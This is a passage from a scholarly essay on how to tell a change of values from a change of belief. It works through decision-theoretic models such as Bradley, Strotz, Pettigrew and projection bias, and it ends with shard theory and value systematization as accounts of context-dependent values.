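| This itself, in the flu season | −7 | 7 |

Whether or not her movements become known, sharing is better than withholding by 10, because of the infections it prevents. In the pandemic, the desirability of sharing was

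0.8 × (2 − 2) + 0.2 × (8 + 2) = 2,

and that of withholding was −2. In the flu season, the desirability of sharing is

0.8 × (2 − 7) + 0.2 × (8 + 7) = −1,

and that of withholding is 1. The conditional desirabilities are the same both times, so she cares as much as ever about preventing infections. What changed is how much she minds people knowing where she goes.

Because her conditional desirabilities are fixed, her new ranking of sharing and withholding comes from a change in her attitudes to the αᵢ. This doesn't settle whether she changed how probable she thinks the αᵢ are or how desirable she finds them.

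Even a change in desirability may not be a change of values. She may mind more because she has discovered that the office sells its records. If we included that proposition among the αᵢ, this would be a change in belief. The equations apply to any suitable set of propositions, but do not determine which set is detailed enough. Strohmaier and Messerli note that Jeffrey's theory also does not distinguish fundamental from derived preferences by itself, because it treats all preferences as preferences between propositions.

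An agent's conditional attitudes can also change. The woman might come to think it wrong to help an office that tracks people, and then sharing would no longer be 10 better than withholding. In *Radical probabilism and Bayesian conditioning*, Bradley (2005) argues that a change of belief can give an agent reason to change its conditional beliefs, so he regards conditioning as a tool of judgement rather than a valid rule of inference. In *The kinematics of belief and desire*, Bradley (2007) likewise treats a change of preference as making up one's mind, rather than as a mechanical product of desires and information.

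Grüne-Yanoff (2011), in *Preference change and conservatism*, finds Bradley's model unrealistic and compares it with one by Sven Ove Hansson. In Hansson's model, an agent that revises one preference keeps the rest of its ranking as close as possible to the old one. Bradley's equations do not guarantee this. But whether an agent's values have changed is a different question from how much of its old ranking it should keep.

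A more relevant limitation is that the equations cover preferences that reverse, but not preferences that an agent gains or loses. For those cases, Bradley represents the agent as a group of *avatars*, who agree about everything the agent has settled and disagree about the rest. For example, the woman who thinks that a unit of health is worth between two and three units of privacy has an avatar for each weight in that range. They disagree about whether 5 units of each good is better than 4 of health and 7.5 of privacy. If she decides that health is worth at most 2.4 times as much as privacy, all the remaining avatars prefer the second option. She has then gained a preference without reversing one, and if that preference is fundamental, her values have changed.

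### Lasting shifts in what an agent cares about

Dietrich and List's model of non-informational preference change describes conversions like the businessman's without adding to the agent's beliefs. Each option has a position on several dimensions, and only some of these are motivationally salient. They prove that, under conditions much like those on properties in their general theory, an agent's rankings have a simple additive form. If S is the set of salient dimensions, the utility of an option x is

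u_S(x) = Σ vⱼ(xⱼ),

where the sum runs over the dimensions in S, and vⱼ(xⱼ) is the value of x's position on dimension j. The functions vⱼ never change, so the agent's preferences can change only through S. (The proof that every such agent fits this form requires at least three dimensions that could each affect its preferences.)

Dietrich and List give an example about cars. Suppose a large car scores 8 for convenience and 2 for energy efficiency, and a small car scores 4 and 7. A buyer who considers only convenience prefers the large car by 8 to 4. If efficiency becomes salient too, he prefers the small one by 11 to 10. Dietrich and List deny that information alone explains why many buyers switched, because buyers knew all along that large cars use a lot of fuel. Fuel also became more expensive, but they presume that preferences changed even after allowing for this.

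A dimension can also stop being salient. They mention poor people who grow rich, catch "affluenza" and stop caring about anything to do with poverty, though they still remember all the facts. It is hard to say what such people could have learned.

What is salient to someone can shift without their values changing, as with William's manners around chocolate. A reminder would presumably embarrass William, but the businessman could think about his old priorities at length and still prefer to give his money away. A shift that lasts is more likely to be a change of values, but this isn't proof, because people can overlook something for years.

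Strohmaier and Messerli object that, in this model, even a lasting shift is not fundamental, because the agent's preferences between options still derive from a fixed ranking of sets of properties. This objection seems hasty, since Pauline and Bonnie could share such a ranking even though only Pauline cares about manners.

Strohmaier and Messerli's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that the model leaves out changes in how an agent weighs the considerations that motivate it. Suppose that Paris counts mathematics against a course whenever she considers it. If physics has a lot of mathematics and medicine has better teachers, no change in salience could make her prefer physics, so the model rules out her becoming an enthusiastic mathematician. They know of no principle of rationality that forbids such a change, and they doubt that any psychological law does.

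The woman's case raises the same problem. If she considered both health and privacy in both years, the additive formula gives the same result each time. In this model she can start or stop caring about privacy, but she cannot come to care about it more. An observer could avoid this problem by supposing that a further dimension, such as dignity, became salient in the flu season, but without independent evidence that explanation would be as ad hoc as those in Stigler and Becker.

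### Estimating changes of taste from purchases

Economists often have long records of what people bought, and a record can be inconsistent with every constant ranking. Suppose that in one year a packet of cigarettes costs 2 and a unit of other goods costs 1, and a man spends 10 on 4 packets and 2 units. The next year cigarettes cost 1 and other goods cost 2, and he spends 10 on 2 packets and 4 units. In each year he could have bought the other year's bundle for only 8. If he prefers more goods to fewer, no single ranking explains both purchases.

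As with the apple and the banana, he may have made a mistake or changed his tastes, or the record may omit something relevant, such as a bout of pneumonia. Consistent purchases would not have shown that his tastes stayed the same, either. If he had been much poorer in the first year, he could not have afforded the later bundle then, so his purchases would have been consistent however much his tastes changed.

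Adams, Blundell and colleagues (2015), in *Prices versus preferences*, developed a way to calculate the smallest change of taste that would account for such a record. They assume that a consumer's utility from a bundle q in period t is

u(q, αₜ) = v(q) + αₜ q¹,

where q¹ is the amount of tobacco in the bundle. The function v is the same in every period, and αₜ represents the consumer's current taste for tobacco. If αₜ is negative, each unit of tobacco adds less to utility than v alone would imply.

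A loss of taste has the same effect on purchases as a higher price. Let pₜ¹ be the price of tobacco, and λₜ the amount of utility that the consumer gets from an extra unit of money. He then buys what someone with the utility function v would buy if tobacco had the *virtual price*

pₜ¹ − αₜ/λₜ.

In the example, suppose v describes the man's tastes in the first year. If cigarettes had a virtual price of 2 in the second year, both bundles would cost 12. At any higher virtual price, the first year's bundle would cost more than the second year's, so the conflict disappears. His taste for cigarettes must therefore have declined by at least the equivalent of a price rise of 1.

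For longer records, Adams and colleagues have a computer look for numbers vₜ, λₜ and αₜ such that, for every two periods s and t,

vₛ − vₜ + αₜ(qₛ¹ − qₜ¹) ≤ λₜ pₜ · (qₛ − qₜ),

where pₜ · (qₛ − qₜ) is how much more bundle s would cost than bundle t at the prices of period t. (A further condition ensures that more tobacco never lowers v.) If every αₜ is 0, these are the standard conditions, due to Sydney Afriat, for one unchanging utility function to explain all the purchases. The computer sets αₜ to 0 in the first period and makes the sum of the squares of the others as small as possible.

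They applied the method to British households between 1980 and 2000, using a large spending survey at two-year intervals. They followed people aged 25 to 35 in 1980, and grouped them by education and by how much they smoked. The price of tobacco rose considerably relative to other prices over this period. To prevent rising incomes from hiding conflicts, they estimated what each group would have bought with only enough money to afford the previous period's bundle.

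Higher prices could not fully explain the decline in smoking in any group. Among light and moderate smokers, the tastes of more educated people shifted further away from tobacco than those of less educated people. Among heavy smokers, the difference between education groups was not statistically significant, and in several periods the less educated showed no significant change in taste. When Adams and colleagues also accounted for drinking, they found very little change in taste among people who both smoked and drank heavily.

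These results depend on assuming that the taste for tobacco changed, rather than the taste for another good. Adams and colleagues prove that if people buy a different amount of one good in every period, a changing taste for that good can explain any set of purchases. An analyst could therefore have explained the same record by a changing taste for bread, provided that people never bought the same amount of bread twice. The method cannot show which taste changed, although it can measure the change once a taste has been chosen.

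There was independent evidence of a change in taste for tobacco. Between 1984 and 1996, the share of highly educated people who believed that smoking causes heart disease rose from 45 to 83 per cent, and the share of less educated people from 40 to 72 per cent. But this evidence also suggests that much of the change in taste was derived from a change in belief. Someone who always wanted to avoid heart disease, and then learned that smoking causes it, has a lower αₜ and the same values as before. Adams and colleagues do not draw this distinction. They describe campaigns that discourage smoking as a "taste-tax" because they raise the virtual price of tobacco.

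The method needs several other assumptions. The survey did not follow the same individuals, so Adams and colleagues had to assume that people kept their places in the order from lightest to heaviest smoker. They also assumed that all the groups had the same function v, and that smoking in one period did not affect the taste for it in the next, hoping that two years between observations would be long enough for habits to weaken. Stigler and Becker would be unlikely to accept this last assumption, because their theory explains addiction by the lasting effects of past consumption. And if smokers were responding to an unrecorded change, such as a workplace smoking ban, their response would also count as a change of taste in the calculation.

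The health office could similarly estimate a change in the woman's tastes by offering her money for her data. If she shared it for nothing during the pandemic and now wants £20, her price has risen by at least £20. But this increase would reflect both how much she cares about privacy and what she expects the office to do with the data, much as Mr Smith's bets reflected both his values and his beliefs. To find out whether she cares more about privacy than she used to, the office would also have to ask what she thinks happens to her records.

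## How an agent regards the rankings it will have later

The woman's attitude during the pandemic toward her own later refusal is further evidence about her values. Suppose the health office had offered her a consent form that would have obliged her to share her data in every later flu season. She might have turned it down because she already thought flu was no reason to hand over a record of her movements, or because she didn't know what she would want by then. But she might have signed it, and even paid to sign it, because she foresaw that she would stop caring about other people's infections and wanted to prevent herself from acting on that indifference.

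If she turned down the form for the first reason, her later refusal followed from a view she already held. If she paid to sign it, her later self wanted something that her earlier self opposed. This suggests testing for a change of values by asking whether the agent now endorses the choice it will make in the other context or would pay to prevent it.

### Conditional plans and abandoned plans

On Monday, a man plans to take a walk on Saturday if it is dry and visit a museum if it rains. He is following his plan if it rains and he goes to the museum, but he has abandoned it if it is dry and he stays in bed. An agent is *dynamically consistent* if, having chosen a plan that covers every contingency, it still prefers to carry out the rest of the plan whichever contingency arises.

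An agent with the earlier table for health and privacy meets this condition. Its best plan for next year is to secure health if there is a pandemic and privacy if there is not, which is worth 0.6 either way. Signing the form would bind it to health, which has an expected value of 0.4 + 0.2q, where q is the probability it assigns to a pandemic next year. This is 0.2(1 − q) less than the value of its best plan, so it has no reason to sign.

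People also abandon plans when nothing unexpected has happened. The economist Robert Strotz (1956), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, traced this to the way they discount the future. He separates two reasons for giving a future pleasure a certain weight. Someone may look forward to champagne on 26 September because it is her birthday, or care little about it because it is months away. The first reason stays the same as the date approaches, but the second does not. At date τ, Strotz's consumer ranks plans by the sum over all dates t of

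λ(t − τ) × u(C(t), t),

where C(t) is consumption at t, u is its utility at that date, and λ is a weight that depends only on how far away the date is. (Strotz uses an integral.)

Suppose a man weights utility by λ, which is 1 for the present, 1/2 for a year ahead and 1/3 for two years ahead, and he can have either 10 units of utility in 1957 or 16 in 1958. In 1956 the 10 units are worth 5 to him and the 16 are worth about 5.3, so he plans to wait for the 16. In 1957 the 10 units are worth 10 and the 16 are worth 8, so he takes the 10. Strotz proves that such reversals are impossible in general only if λ(t) = kᵗ for some constant k, so that each further year of delay reduces the weight by the same proportion. With weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/4, the man would prefer the 10 units in both 1956 and 1957.

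The man uses the same function λ every year, so he has a single ranking that never changes if we describe his options as "10 units a year from now" and "10 units now". The conflict remains under this description, because in 1956 he would still give something up to stop himself from taking the 10 in 1957.

Strotz calls such payments *precommitment*. He chose to receive his own academic salary in twelve instalments instead of nine, giving up interest he could have used. Someone who cannot bind himself can reject any plan he knows he will not follow and choose the best of the rest, which Strotz calls *consistent planning*. Strotz thought parents teach most children to plan this way. In his view, some of these children come to discount at a constant rate, so their tastes really change. Others only learn to act as if they discounted at a constant rate, and still binge occasionally.

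According to Strotz, people bind themselves less often than his theory would suggest because they are uncertain about their future tastes and opportunities. For the same reason, they pay to keep their options open.

### Choosing a menu for a later self

An agent's choice of menus can show what it believes about its later preferences. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, imagine someone who chooses now which dishes will be available at a dinner several months away. If she knew whether she would prefer fish or curry by then, a menu with only that dish would be as good to her as a menu with both. If she prefers the menu with both to either dish alone, she must think that she could end up preferring either one.

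This idea comes from the economist David Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*. An agent has a *preference for flexibility* if it ranks every menu at least as high as any smaller menu contained in it. Kreps showed that, under mild conditions, such an agent ranks menus as if it assigned to each menu A the value

V(A) = Σ max U(x, s),

where the maximum is over the options x in A, and the sum is over a set of *subjective states* s. Each subjective state is a preference that the agent might have later. In Savage's theory the theorist lists the states beforehand, but here the theorist infers them from the agent's ranking of menus.

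Different expectations about later rankings can explain the same preferences among menus. Suppose the diner chooses among menus of fish, pasta and curry, and always prefers a longer menu to a shorter one. She may expect to crave exactly one dish without knowing which. Or she might expect to be in one of three moods, in which she would rank the dishes fish, curry, pasta; or pasta, fish, curry; or curry, pasta, fish. If her first, second and third choices are worth 3, 2 and 1 in each mood, then the best available dish is worth a total across the three moods of 6 on any one-dish menu, 8 on any two-dish menu and 9 on the full menu. Both accounts therefore fit her preference for longer menus equally well.

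Dekel and colleagues remove the ambiguity by putting lotteries on the menu. Let the menu be fish or a coin toss between pasta and curry, and add a coin toss between fish and pasta. If she will crave only one dish, the addition is useless to her. On the other account, it is worth 2.5 in the second mood, when the other two options are worth only 2. Dekel and colleagues prove that an agent's ranking of such menus determines an essentially unique set of possible later preferences, provided that each of these satisfies expected utility theory. (How probable the agent thinks each one is remains as hard to determine as Mr Smith's beliefs.)

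They also drop the assumption that a larger menu is never worse, so they allow for agents that want to limit their own later choices. A numerical example shows the difference between the two attitudes. Suppose an agent will be in one of two equally likely moods when it chooses between a and b.

| Option | First mood | Second mood |
|---|---|---|
| a | 3 | 0 |
| b | 1 | 2 |

An agent that accepts both moods judges each outcome by the mood it will be in when it receives that outcome. It values {a} at (3 + 0)/2 = 1.5 and {b} at (1 + 2)/2 = 1.5. From {a, b} it will pick a in the first mood and b in the second, so it values that menu at (3 + 2)/2 = 2.5. It would therefore give up as much as 1 unit of value to have both options instead of only one.

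Suppose the agent is in the first mood and judges everything by that mood. It values {a} at 3. It expects to pick a from {a, b} half the time and b the other half, so it values that menu at (3 + 1)/2 = 2. It would give up as much as 1 unit of value to have b removed.

If both agents end up with {a, b}, they make the same choices from it, so an observer who records only those choices cannot tell which agent endorses its second mood and which sees it as a threat.

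But an agent may want a smaller menu without disagreeing with the choice it would make from the larger one. The economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, in *Temptation and Self-Control* (2001), describe agents for whom resisting an option is unpleasant. They give each option x a value u(x) by the agent's considered ranking and a value v(x) by how tempting it is. A menu A is then worth

max [u(x) + v(x)] − max v(y),

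where x and y each range over the options in A. Let a salad have u = 5 and v = 0, and a burger u = 2 and v = 2. The salad alone is worth 5. If both are on the menu, the agent still picks the salad, because 5 is more than 4, but the menu is worth only 5 − 2 = 3. It would pay up to 2 to avoid a burger that it is never going to eat. Dekel and colleagues mention two further reasons for wanting fewer options, which are that commitment can be a strategic advantage and that long menus are hard to analyse. So if the woman had paid to sign the consent form, she might have wanted only to avoid the annual worry of deciding.

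### Paying to swap

A merchant can apparently profit from anyone whose ranking reverses. Suppose the two-mood agent has a. In its second mood, it pays the merchant to swap a for b, and when its first mood returns, it pays him again to swap back. The agent then has a again but less money. Philosophers call such a series of trades a *money pump*.

An agent that pays for each swap is not necessarily being exploited, because it uses the goods between swaps. Suppose its moods alternate daily, it enjoys whichever good it has that day, and each swap costs 0.5. If it keeps a, it gets 3 one day and 0 the next, an average of 1.5. If it swaps every day, it gets 3 one day and 2 the next, less 0.5 a day, an average of 2. The merchant profits by supplying the good that suits the agent's mood that day, much like someone who rents out umbrellas when it rains.

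The payments are a fair price for that agent, but a loss for one that judges every day by its first mood. By that standard, swapping is worth 3 on some days and 1 on others, which averages 1.5 after the payment of 0.5 a day. The agent could have kept a without paying and had 3 every day.

A money pump is more troubling if all the trades concern a single outcome. The philosopher Frank Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets*, describes a customer who gets orange juice from a stall every morning unless he changes his order. Today he would pay 10 cents to have coffee instead the day after tomorrow. He knows that tomorrow he will pay 10 cents to change that same order back to juice. If he makes both trades, he gets the juice he would have had anyway and is 20 cents poorer. He never drank any coffee in between, so he is worse off by both of his rankings. (If he had learned overnight that the coffee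 was stale, the second payment would have been a sensible response to news.)

As Arntzenius points out, a customer who foresees the second trade can refuse the first. He then keeps his 20 cents and gets juice, although today he would rather have coffee. He would still pay 10 cents today for an order he could not change, and this willingness to pay is the test's evidence of a conflict. Changing tastes do not always create such a conflict. *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* studies agents whose tastes change but who never revise their plans, and argues that this can make them less vulnerable to such losses.

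In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Richard Pettigrew (2018) denies that being open to exploitation makes anyone irrational. He imagines that in the morning he prefers a ticket for *Hamilton*, and in the afternoon he prefers one for *In the Heights*. He pays for *Hamilton*, then pays again to swap it for the *In the Heights* ticket he could have had free. If he had preferred *In the Heights* all day, he would have avoided the loss. But if nobody had offered him a swap in the afternoon, that steadier preference would have got him *In the Heights*, which is the worse result by the ranking he actually had in the morning. No other set of preferences would serve him better in every situation.

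Defenders of similar arguments about belief say that the sure loss only illustrates an inconsistency in what the agent thinks. Pettigrew replies that when preferences change, we already know about the inconsistency and are asking whether it is irrational. His reply is persuasive, but the money pump can still show whether two rankings conflict about the same outcome or only apply to different outcomes.

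### Desire Reflection

Arntzenius turns the absence of such conflicts into a principle, *Desire Reflection*. If Des₁(X) is how desirable an agent finds X now and Des₂(X) is how desirable it will find X later, then

Des₁(X) = E₁[Des₂(X)],

where E₁ is the average over the agent's possible later attitudes, weighted by how probable it thinks each one is now. The principle allows tastes to change. You may like bananas better than oranges today and know that tomorrow you will like oranges better. But you may not prefer to receive a banana for tomorrow's lunch while knowing that tomorrow morning you will prefer to receive an orange for that same lunch.

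An agent can satisfy Desire Reflection and still be certain that its attitudes will change. One of Pettigrew's examples is Effie, who is 20 and indifferent about joining the army. She knows that by 30 she will either admire or dislike a soldier's life, that the two are equally likely, and that enlisting won't affect which. Suppose enlisting is worth 5 to her now and will be worth either 8.2 or 1.8 to her at 30. She satisfies the principle, because 0.5 × 8.2 + 0.5 × 1.8 = 5.

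Whether Effie's values will have changed depends on what values are. Pettigrew contrasts two views. *Objectivists* think there is a fact about how valuable soldiering is, and that Effie will have changed her opinion about it. *Subjectivists* think there is no such fact, and that what she values will have changed. The numbers are the same on either view, so we can't use Desire Reflection to distinguish a change of values from a change of belief about what is valuable.

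Arntzenius relies only on a weaker principle, that new evidence alone should not cause a violation. He argues for it by comparing your future self to a friend who shares your values and initial beliefs but has since learned something he isn't allowed to tell you. If this friend advises you what to do, you should follow his advice.

Schwarz gives a counterexample even to this version in *Desire Reflection* (2008). Mary can pay $1 for a lottery ticket with a 50 per cent chance of winning $1,000. Through an administrative error, she has a 0.0001 chance of winning without a ticket. She sensibly buys one, but later forgets whether she did, and then learns whether she won. Whether she won or lost, she will hope that she didn't buy a ticket, since she would then be a dollar richer. She could therefore be certain beforehand that she would later hope she hadn't bought the ticket, even though she was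 right to buy it.

Schwarz keeps the conditional principle that if an agent supposes she will later find something desirable to a certain degree, she should find it equally desirable now, under that supposition. Mary satisfies this principle. If she supposes that not having a ticket will later seem worth $1,000 to her, she is supposing that she will win, and winning without a ticket is already worth $1,000 to her. Arntzenius could also restrict his principle to information that an agent could have had before acting. This would exclude Mary's case, because nobody could have told her the result of the draw before she decided whether to enter.

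Elizabeth Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, raises a more general objection. She considers a fourteen-year-old who is wondering whether to have a child. The girl knows that if she does, she will love the child and be glad she had it. This later preference will be reasonable, and will not rest on misleading evidence or poor judgement. But it would be unreasonable for her to hold that preference now, because her life will go much better if she waits.

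Harman thinks desires differ from beliefs here. Beliefs always aim at the truth, so someone with better evidence is a good guide to what to believe. Reasonable preferences depend partly on whom one loves, and the girl does not yet love this child. The argument doesn't depend on the girl also being glad if she waited and had another child later. Harman also denies that both choices are reasonable, though being glad either way might suggest that they are.

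This case also shows that the test is ambiguous. The girl may endorse the ranking she would have as a mother, in that she would think it dreadful not to love a child she had. She can still want to prevent the choice that would lead to it.

### Approving of values one does not yet have

The test gives the right answer in some cases. Pettigrew's Fernando can sign a binding agreement now to give 10 per cent of his pension to effective charities. He wants to sign, although he knows that when he retires he will prefer to give the money to his children. If he will have learned nothing new about charities or his children by then, he is trying to prevent a change of values from affecting what he does.

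But an agent may also welcome a change. Giang, another of Pettigrew's characters, values seriousness in everything and thinks joking with friends is a waste of time. He would nevertheless like to care a little more about frivolity, as his friend Gail does, and expects to if he spends more time with her. He would not pay to prevent his later choices, yet his values will have changed, because he will enjoy frivolity for its own sake.

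An agent may also want to bind itself even though its values will stay the same. Someone who has just taken magic mushrooms may know that in ten minutes he will be confident that he is floating in outer space. Pettigrew uses this case to argue that people should not always defer to their later beliefs. Such a person might ask a friend to lock the balcony door because his beliefs, not his values, are about to change.

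We can improve the test by asking the agent *why* it approves of its later choice. Suppose that during the pandemic the woman had wanted the office not to get her data in later flu seasons. An observer could have asked whether she would still want this if she were going to be happy to share the data by then. If she said yes, her existing values favoured the refusal. If she said she wouldn't mind the office having it, she was deferring to whatever her later self would want, and her approval is compatible with a complete change of values.

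It is harder to say how far an agent should defer. Pettigrew proposes that a person is like a group whose members are his past, present and future selves. The present self makes the decisions but has to consider the others. For each way s that things could turn out, it should use the utility

U(s) = Σ αᵢ Uᵢ(s),

where Uᵢ is the utility function of self i and the weights αᵢ add up to 1. It then calculates expected utility with its present beliefs. Pettigrew does not average beliefs, because a rational agent's present beliefs already take account of what it knows about its past and future ones. Nothing similar is true of values. If you decide for a group using your own well-informed beliefs, nobody can complain, but they can if you use only your own values.

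In the two-mood case, the agent's preference between menus depends on the weight w that its present self gives to the self that will receive the good. Suppose the present self is in the first mood. If the later self is in the second mood, a is worth 3(1 − w) and b is worth (1 − w) + 2w = 1 + w. Averaged over the two equally likely later moods, the menu {a} is worth 3 − 1.5w and {a, b} is worth 2 + 0.5w. The agent therefore prefers to be bound to a when w is below 1/2 (at w = 0, the menus are worth 3 and 2) and prefers to keep both options when w is above 1/2 (at w = 1, they are worth 1.5 and 2.5). It is indifferent when w is 1/2.

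In an essay for Open for Debate, also called *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021), Pettigrew says that an agent must give some weight to future selves, because present decisions affect them, and to past selves if they made sacrifices that benefit the present self. These duties allow a wide range of weights. So someone who doesn't want children could rationally adopt a child because of what he would value as a parent, and someone else in his position could rationally decline.

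Giving every self equal weight faces what Pettigrew calls the Stoic objection. Suppose you can either fight an oppressive regime or learn to love it. If you fight, you achieve a modest improvement worth 2 to each of your past, present and future selves. If you conform, the result is worth 1 to each of your past and present selves, but 6 to your future self, who has come to approve of the oppression. The averages are 2 and about 2.7, so with equal weights you should conform. Pettigrew finds this intolerable and takes it as a reason not to require equal weights. He also has to assume that the selves' utilities are on a common scale. Strotz had already called the individual over time "an infinity of individuals" and thought that comparing their utilities raised the familiar problems of comparing utilities between people.

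The recommendation can also depend on how finely one describes the outcomes. Pettigrew imagines deciding whether to adopt a girl, Sophie, who may turn out to be an introvert or an extrovert. As he learns about her, he will change how much he values each possibility. If he describes the outcome only as "being Sophie's parent", all his selves value it at 2, compared with 1 for not adopting. If he distinguishes the two ways that Sophie may turn out, his method gives adopting a value of only 0. He answers that one should use a description detailed enough to include everything that any of one's selves will ever care about. That restores a definite answer, but someone who can't foresee what he will care about may not be able to find the right description.

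### What an agent can know about its later rankings

The philosopher L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that people often cannot know enough to decide in the usual way whether to have an experience that would change them. We can learn some things only by experiencing them, such as what it is like to see colour. Some of these experiences also change what we value. Paul thinks that becoming a parent typically does both. Someone without children therefore cannot work out how good parenthood would be for her by imagining it, and she cannot simply rely on her present values either. Paul suggests she could instead decide whether she wants to find out what parenthood is like and who she would become.

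One reply is that she can treat her later utilities like any other unknown quantity. She could assign some probability to loving parenthood and some to hating it, perhaps after asking how it turned out for people like her. Paul objects that someone who bases a personal decision on such statistics is not choosing authentically, because her own point of view plays little part in the choice. Harman (2015), in *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, denies that pregnancy and parenthood are impossible to imagine beforehand. She adds that even if they were, a woman could rationally rely on what mothers tell her. But Harman's earlier argument gives some reason for caution about this testimony, since a mother who says she is glad that her child exists may not mean that her life went better.

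The reply to Paul seems right about whether a rational decision is possible, but the difficulty remains for the test. An agent that cannot imagine its later ranking may approve or disapprove of it because it is mistaken about what that ranking will be.

People make such mistakes even about familiar states. In *Predicting Hunger*, Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen (1998) asked 200 office workers in Amsterdam to choose a snack to receive a week later. Some snacks were healthy, such as apples, and others were unhealthy, such as chocolate bars. The workers chose either just after lunch or late in the afternoon, when most people are hungry, and they knew which of those times the snack would arrive. These are the shares who chose an unhealthy snack.

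| When choosing | Will be hungry | Will have just eaten |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | 78% | 42% |
| Just eaten | 56% | 26% |

The workers partly anticipated how they would feel, since they chose more unhealthy snacks for times when they would be hungry. But their present hunger also affected their choices, by 22 percentage points in one column and 16 in the other, even though it would have passed by the time the snack arrived. When the experimenters returned a week later and let them choose again, far more of them took an unhealthy snack than had ordered one.

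George Loewenstein, Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin (2003) model the effect of present hunger in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility*. An agent in state s′ that predicts the utility of consuming c in state s arrives at

(1 − α) u(c, s) + α u(c, s′),

where α is between 0 and 1. If α is 0, the prediction is correct. If α is 1, the agent assumes that it will feel exactly as it does now. Suppose that a chocolate bar is worth 9 to a hungry man and 2 to one who has eaten, that an apple is worth 7 and 5, and that α is 1/2. After lunch, he predicts that when he is hungry the bar will be worth 5.5 and the apple 6, so he orders the apple. When he is hungry, the bar is worth 9 and the apple 7, so he wants to swap.

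His utility function is the same throughout, and it depends on his hunger in a way that he would endorse if he understood it. But his behaviour looks like that of Strotz's consumer, who abandons a plan although nothing unexpected has happened. If Strotz's consumer predicted his later ranking correctly, he would still oppose it and might pay to bind himself, whereas this man would order the chocolate bar. Both discounting and projection bias probably affected the office workers, because projection bias alone doesn't explain why people who were hungry both times would switch to chocolate.

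Fear may distort people's predictions of what they will want, as hunger does. If the woman was frightened when the office offered her the consent form, she may have assumed that flu would frighten her just as much, and signed because she expected to want to share. Her later refusal would then contradict her prediction without showing that her values had changed. The office could check for this by describing an ordinary flu season to her in detail, including how little she would worry about it, and asking whether she still wanted to be bound.

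## Agents with context-triggered values and no single overall ranking

Asking the woman whether she still wanted to be bound assumes that she had a settled view of her later choices. She might have had one view when frightened and another when calm, with nothing further to decide between them. Dietrich and List's agents have a fundamental ranking behind their varying choices, and Pettigrew's have a present self that weighs up the others. A theory from AI safety research suggests that agents who learn their values from experience may have neither a fundamental ranking nor a present self of this kind.

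### Shard theory

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed *shard theory* in 2022 as an account of what human values are. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from CHAI, the research centre where Turner worked, defines a *shard* as an influence on decisions that past rewards formed and certain contexts activate.

Pope and Turner's main example is a baby who likes juice. When the baby grabs a pouch and drinks, the sweetness activates the brain's reward system. The brain then strengthens the thoughts and movements that led to the reward, so the baby is more likely to grab a pouch the next time it sees one. Later rewards strengthen earlier steps, such as working out where a pouch might be and moving around to find it. Eventually, seeing or thinking of juice makes the baby favour any plan it expects to end in juice. This tendency is its juice shard. When several shards are active,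 they may favour different plans, and Pope and Turner compare the way the brain settles on one to bidding.

The woman's choices fit this account. News of deaths activated her concern for health, and the words "location tracking" might later have activated a dislike of being watched. Dietrich and List would also say that different considerations moved her in each context, but they would add a fixed ranking of bundles of considerations. In shard theory, the strength of each influence also varies with the context. An observer could still summarise her choices, like any choices, with a utility function that takes the context as an input, but she would not be applying that function as a standard when she chose.

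The theory began with little direct evidence. In a 2023 interview on the podcast AXRP, Pope supported it by pointing to similarities between the brain and deep learning, the method behind current AI systems. He said both learn mostly by predicting what comes next, and to a lesser extent from rewards. He also thinks that genes specify little about behaviour in the cortex at birth, so people must learn most of their values. Critics point out that political attitudes are partly heritable, but this is not decisive, since genes could affect how people learn without encoding any political opinions.

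The essay *Shard theory is it true for humans* compares shard theory with psychology and neuroscience. It finds good support for the role of context. In one experiment, people had to find circles of a given colour, and colours that had earned them money in the past kept capturing their attention. But the theory leaves out deliberate control. A dieter who automatically reaches for a juice box may remember the diet and take water instead. People also get many of their long-term aims from what others tell them, without being rewarded themselves. Shard theory therefore seems to explain cravings and habits better than considered plans, and the woman's refusal could be a habit or a considered plan.

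Even in AI, context-dependent values may not require the history of rewards that Pope and Turner describe. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) reports that the values a language model expressed already varied with context before developers had trained it to follow instructions, when it had learned mainly by predicting text. Pope and Turner's theory is also weak because it has no formula for how strong a shard will be in a given context, which makes it compatible with almost any reversal.

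### Pressure towards a single ranking

Some researchers expect this kind of agent to change. The most familiar argument is that it can lose money and get nothing in return, as the customer at the juice stall did.

Whether this gives the agent a reason to change is less clear. Each payment bought something the agent valued more than the money. The complaint relies on its preference for having more money when everything else ends up the same, but it also has the preferences that led it to pay, and it has no way to decide which to give up. Still, people tend to trust the comparison of complete outcomes, as they did when Tversky and Kahneman combined the gambles for them. An agent that made and trusted such comparisons would be under some pressure to change, but an agent that never made them would not.

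Another argument is that an agent's values could all do better if it traded them off consistently. Suppose only health counts for the woman in a pandemic, and only privacy in ordinary years. In the pandemic she posts her medical records online, which gains 1 unit of health and costs 5 of privacy. In an ordinary year she hides her medical history from a new doctor, which gains 1 unit of privacy and costs 5 of health. Over both years she loses 4 units of each, so doing neither would have been better for her health and her privacy. If she made every exchange of this kind, using coin tosses where necessary, she would choose as if she were maximising

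a × (total health) + b × (total privacy),

with the same weights a and b in every context. She would then have the single ranking that she lacked.

But something has to determine how much weight each concern gets. If the strength of each concern depends on the context, she will accept terms that favour health during a pandemic and want to renegotiate them afterwards. The argument shows what she could gain from a consistent policy, but not that she would agree on one or keep to it.

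Richard Ngo describes a different route in *Value systematization*, where an agent *systematises* its values by learning to see them as special cases of a simpler and broader value. Someone who objects to various ways that people harm nature might become an environmentalist, and someone with ordinary moral intuitions might become a utilitarian, who cares primarily about maximising welfare. Ngo compares this to physicists coming to see Newton's mechanics as a special case of relativity. The agent has to balance simplicity against *conservatism*, which means keeping its existing values. Utilitarians care much more about simplicity, so they accept some conclusions that most people find repugnant.

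Systematisation can be a change of values in the sense used here. In one of Ngo's examples, a person who values honesty for its own sake becomes a utilitarian, concludes that honesty matters only for its effects, and starts lying whenever it is useful. Her fundamental preference for honesty has become a derived one. In terms of shards, Ngo says bargaining may leave some with almost no power.

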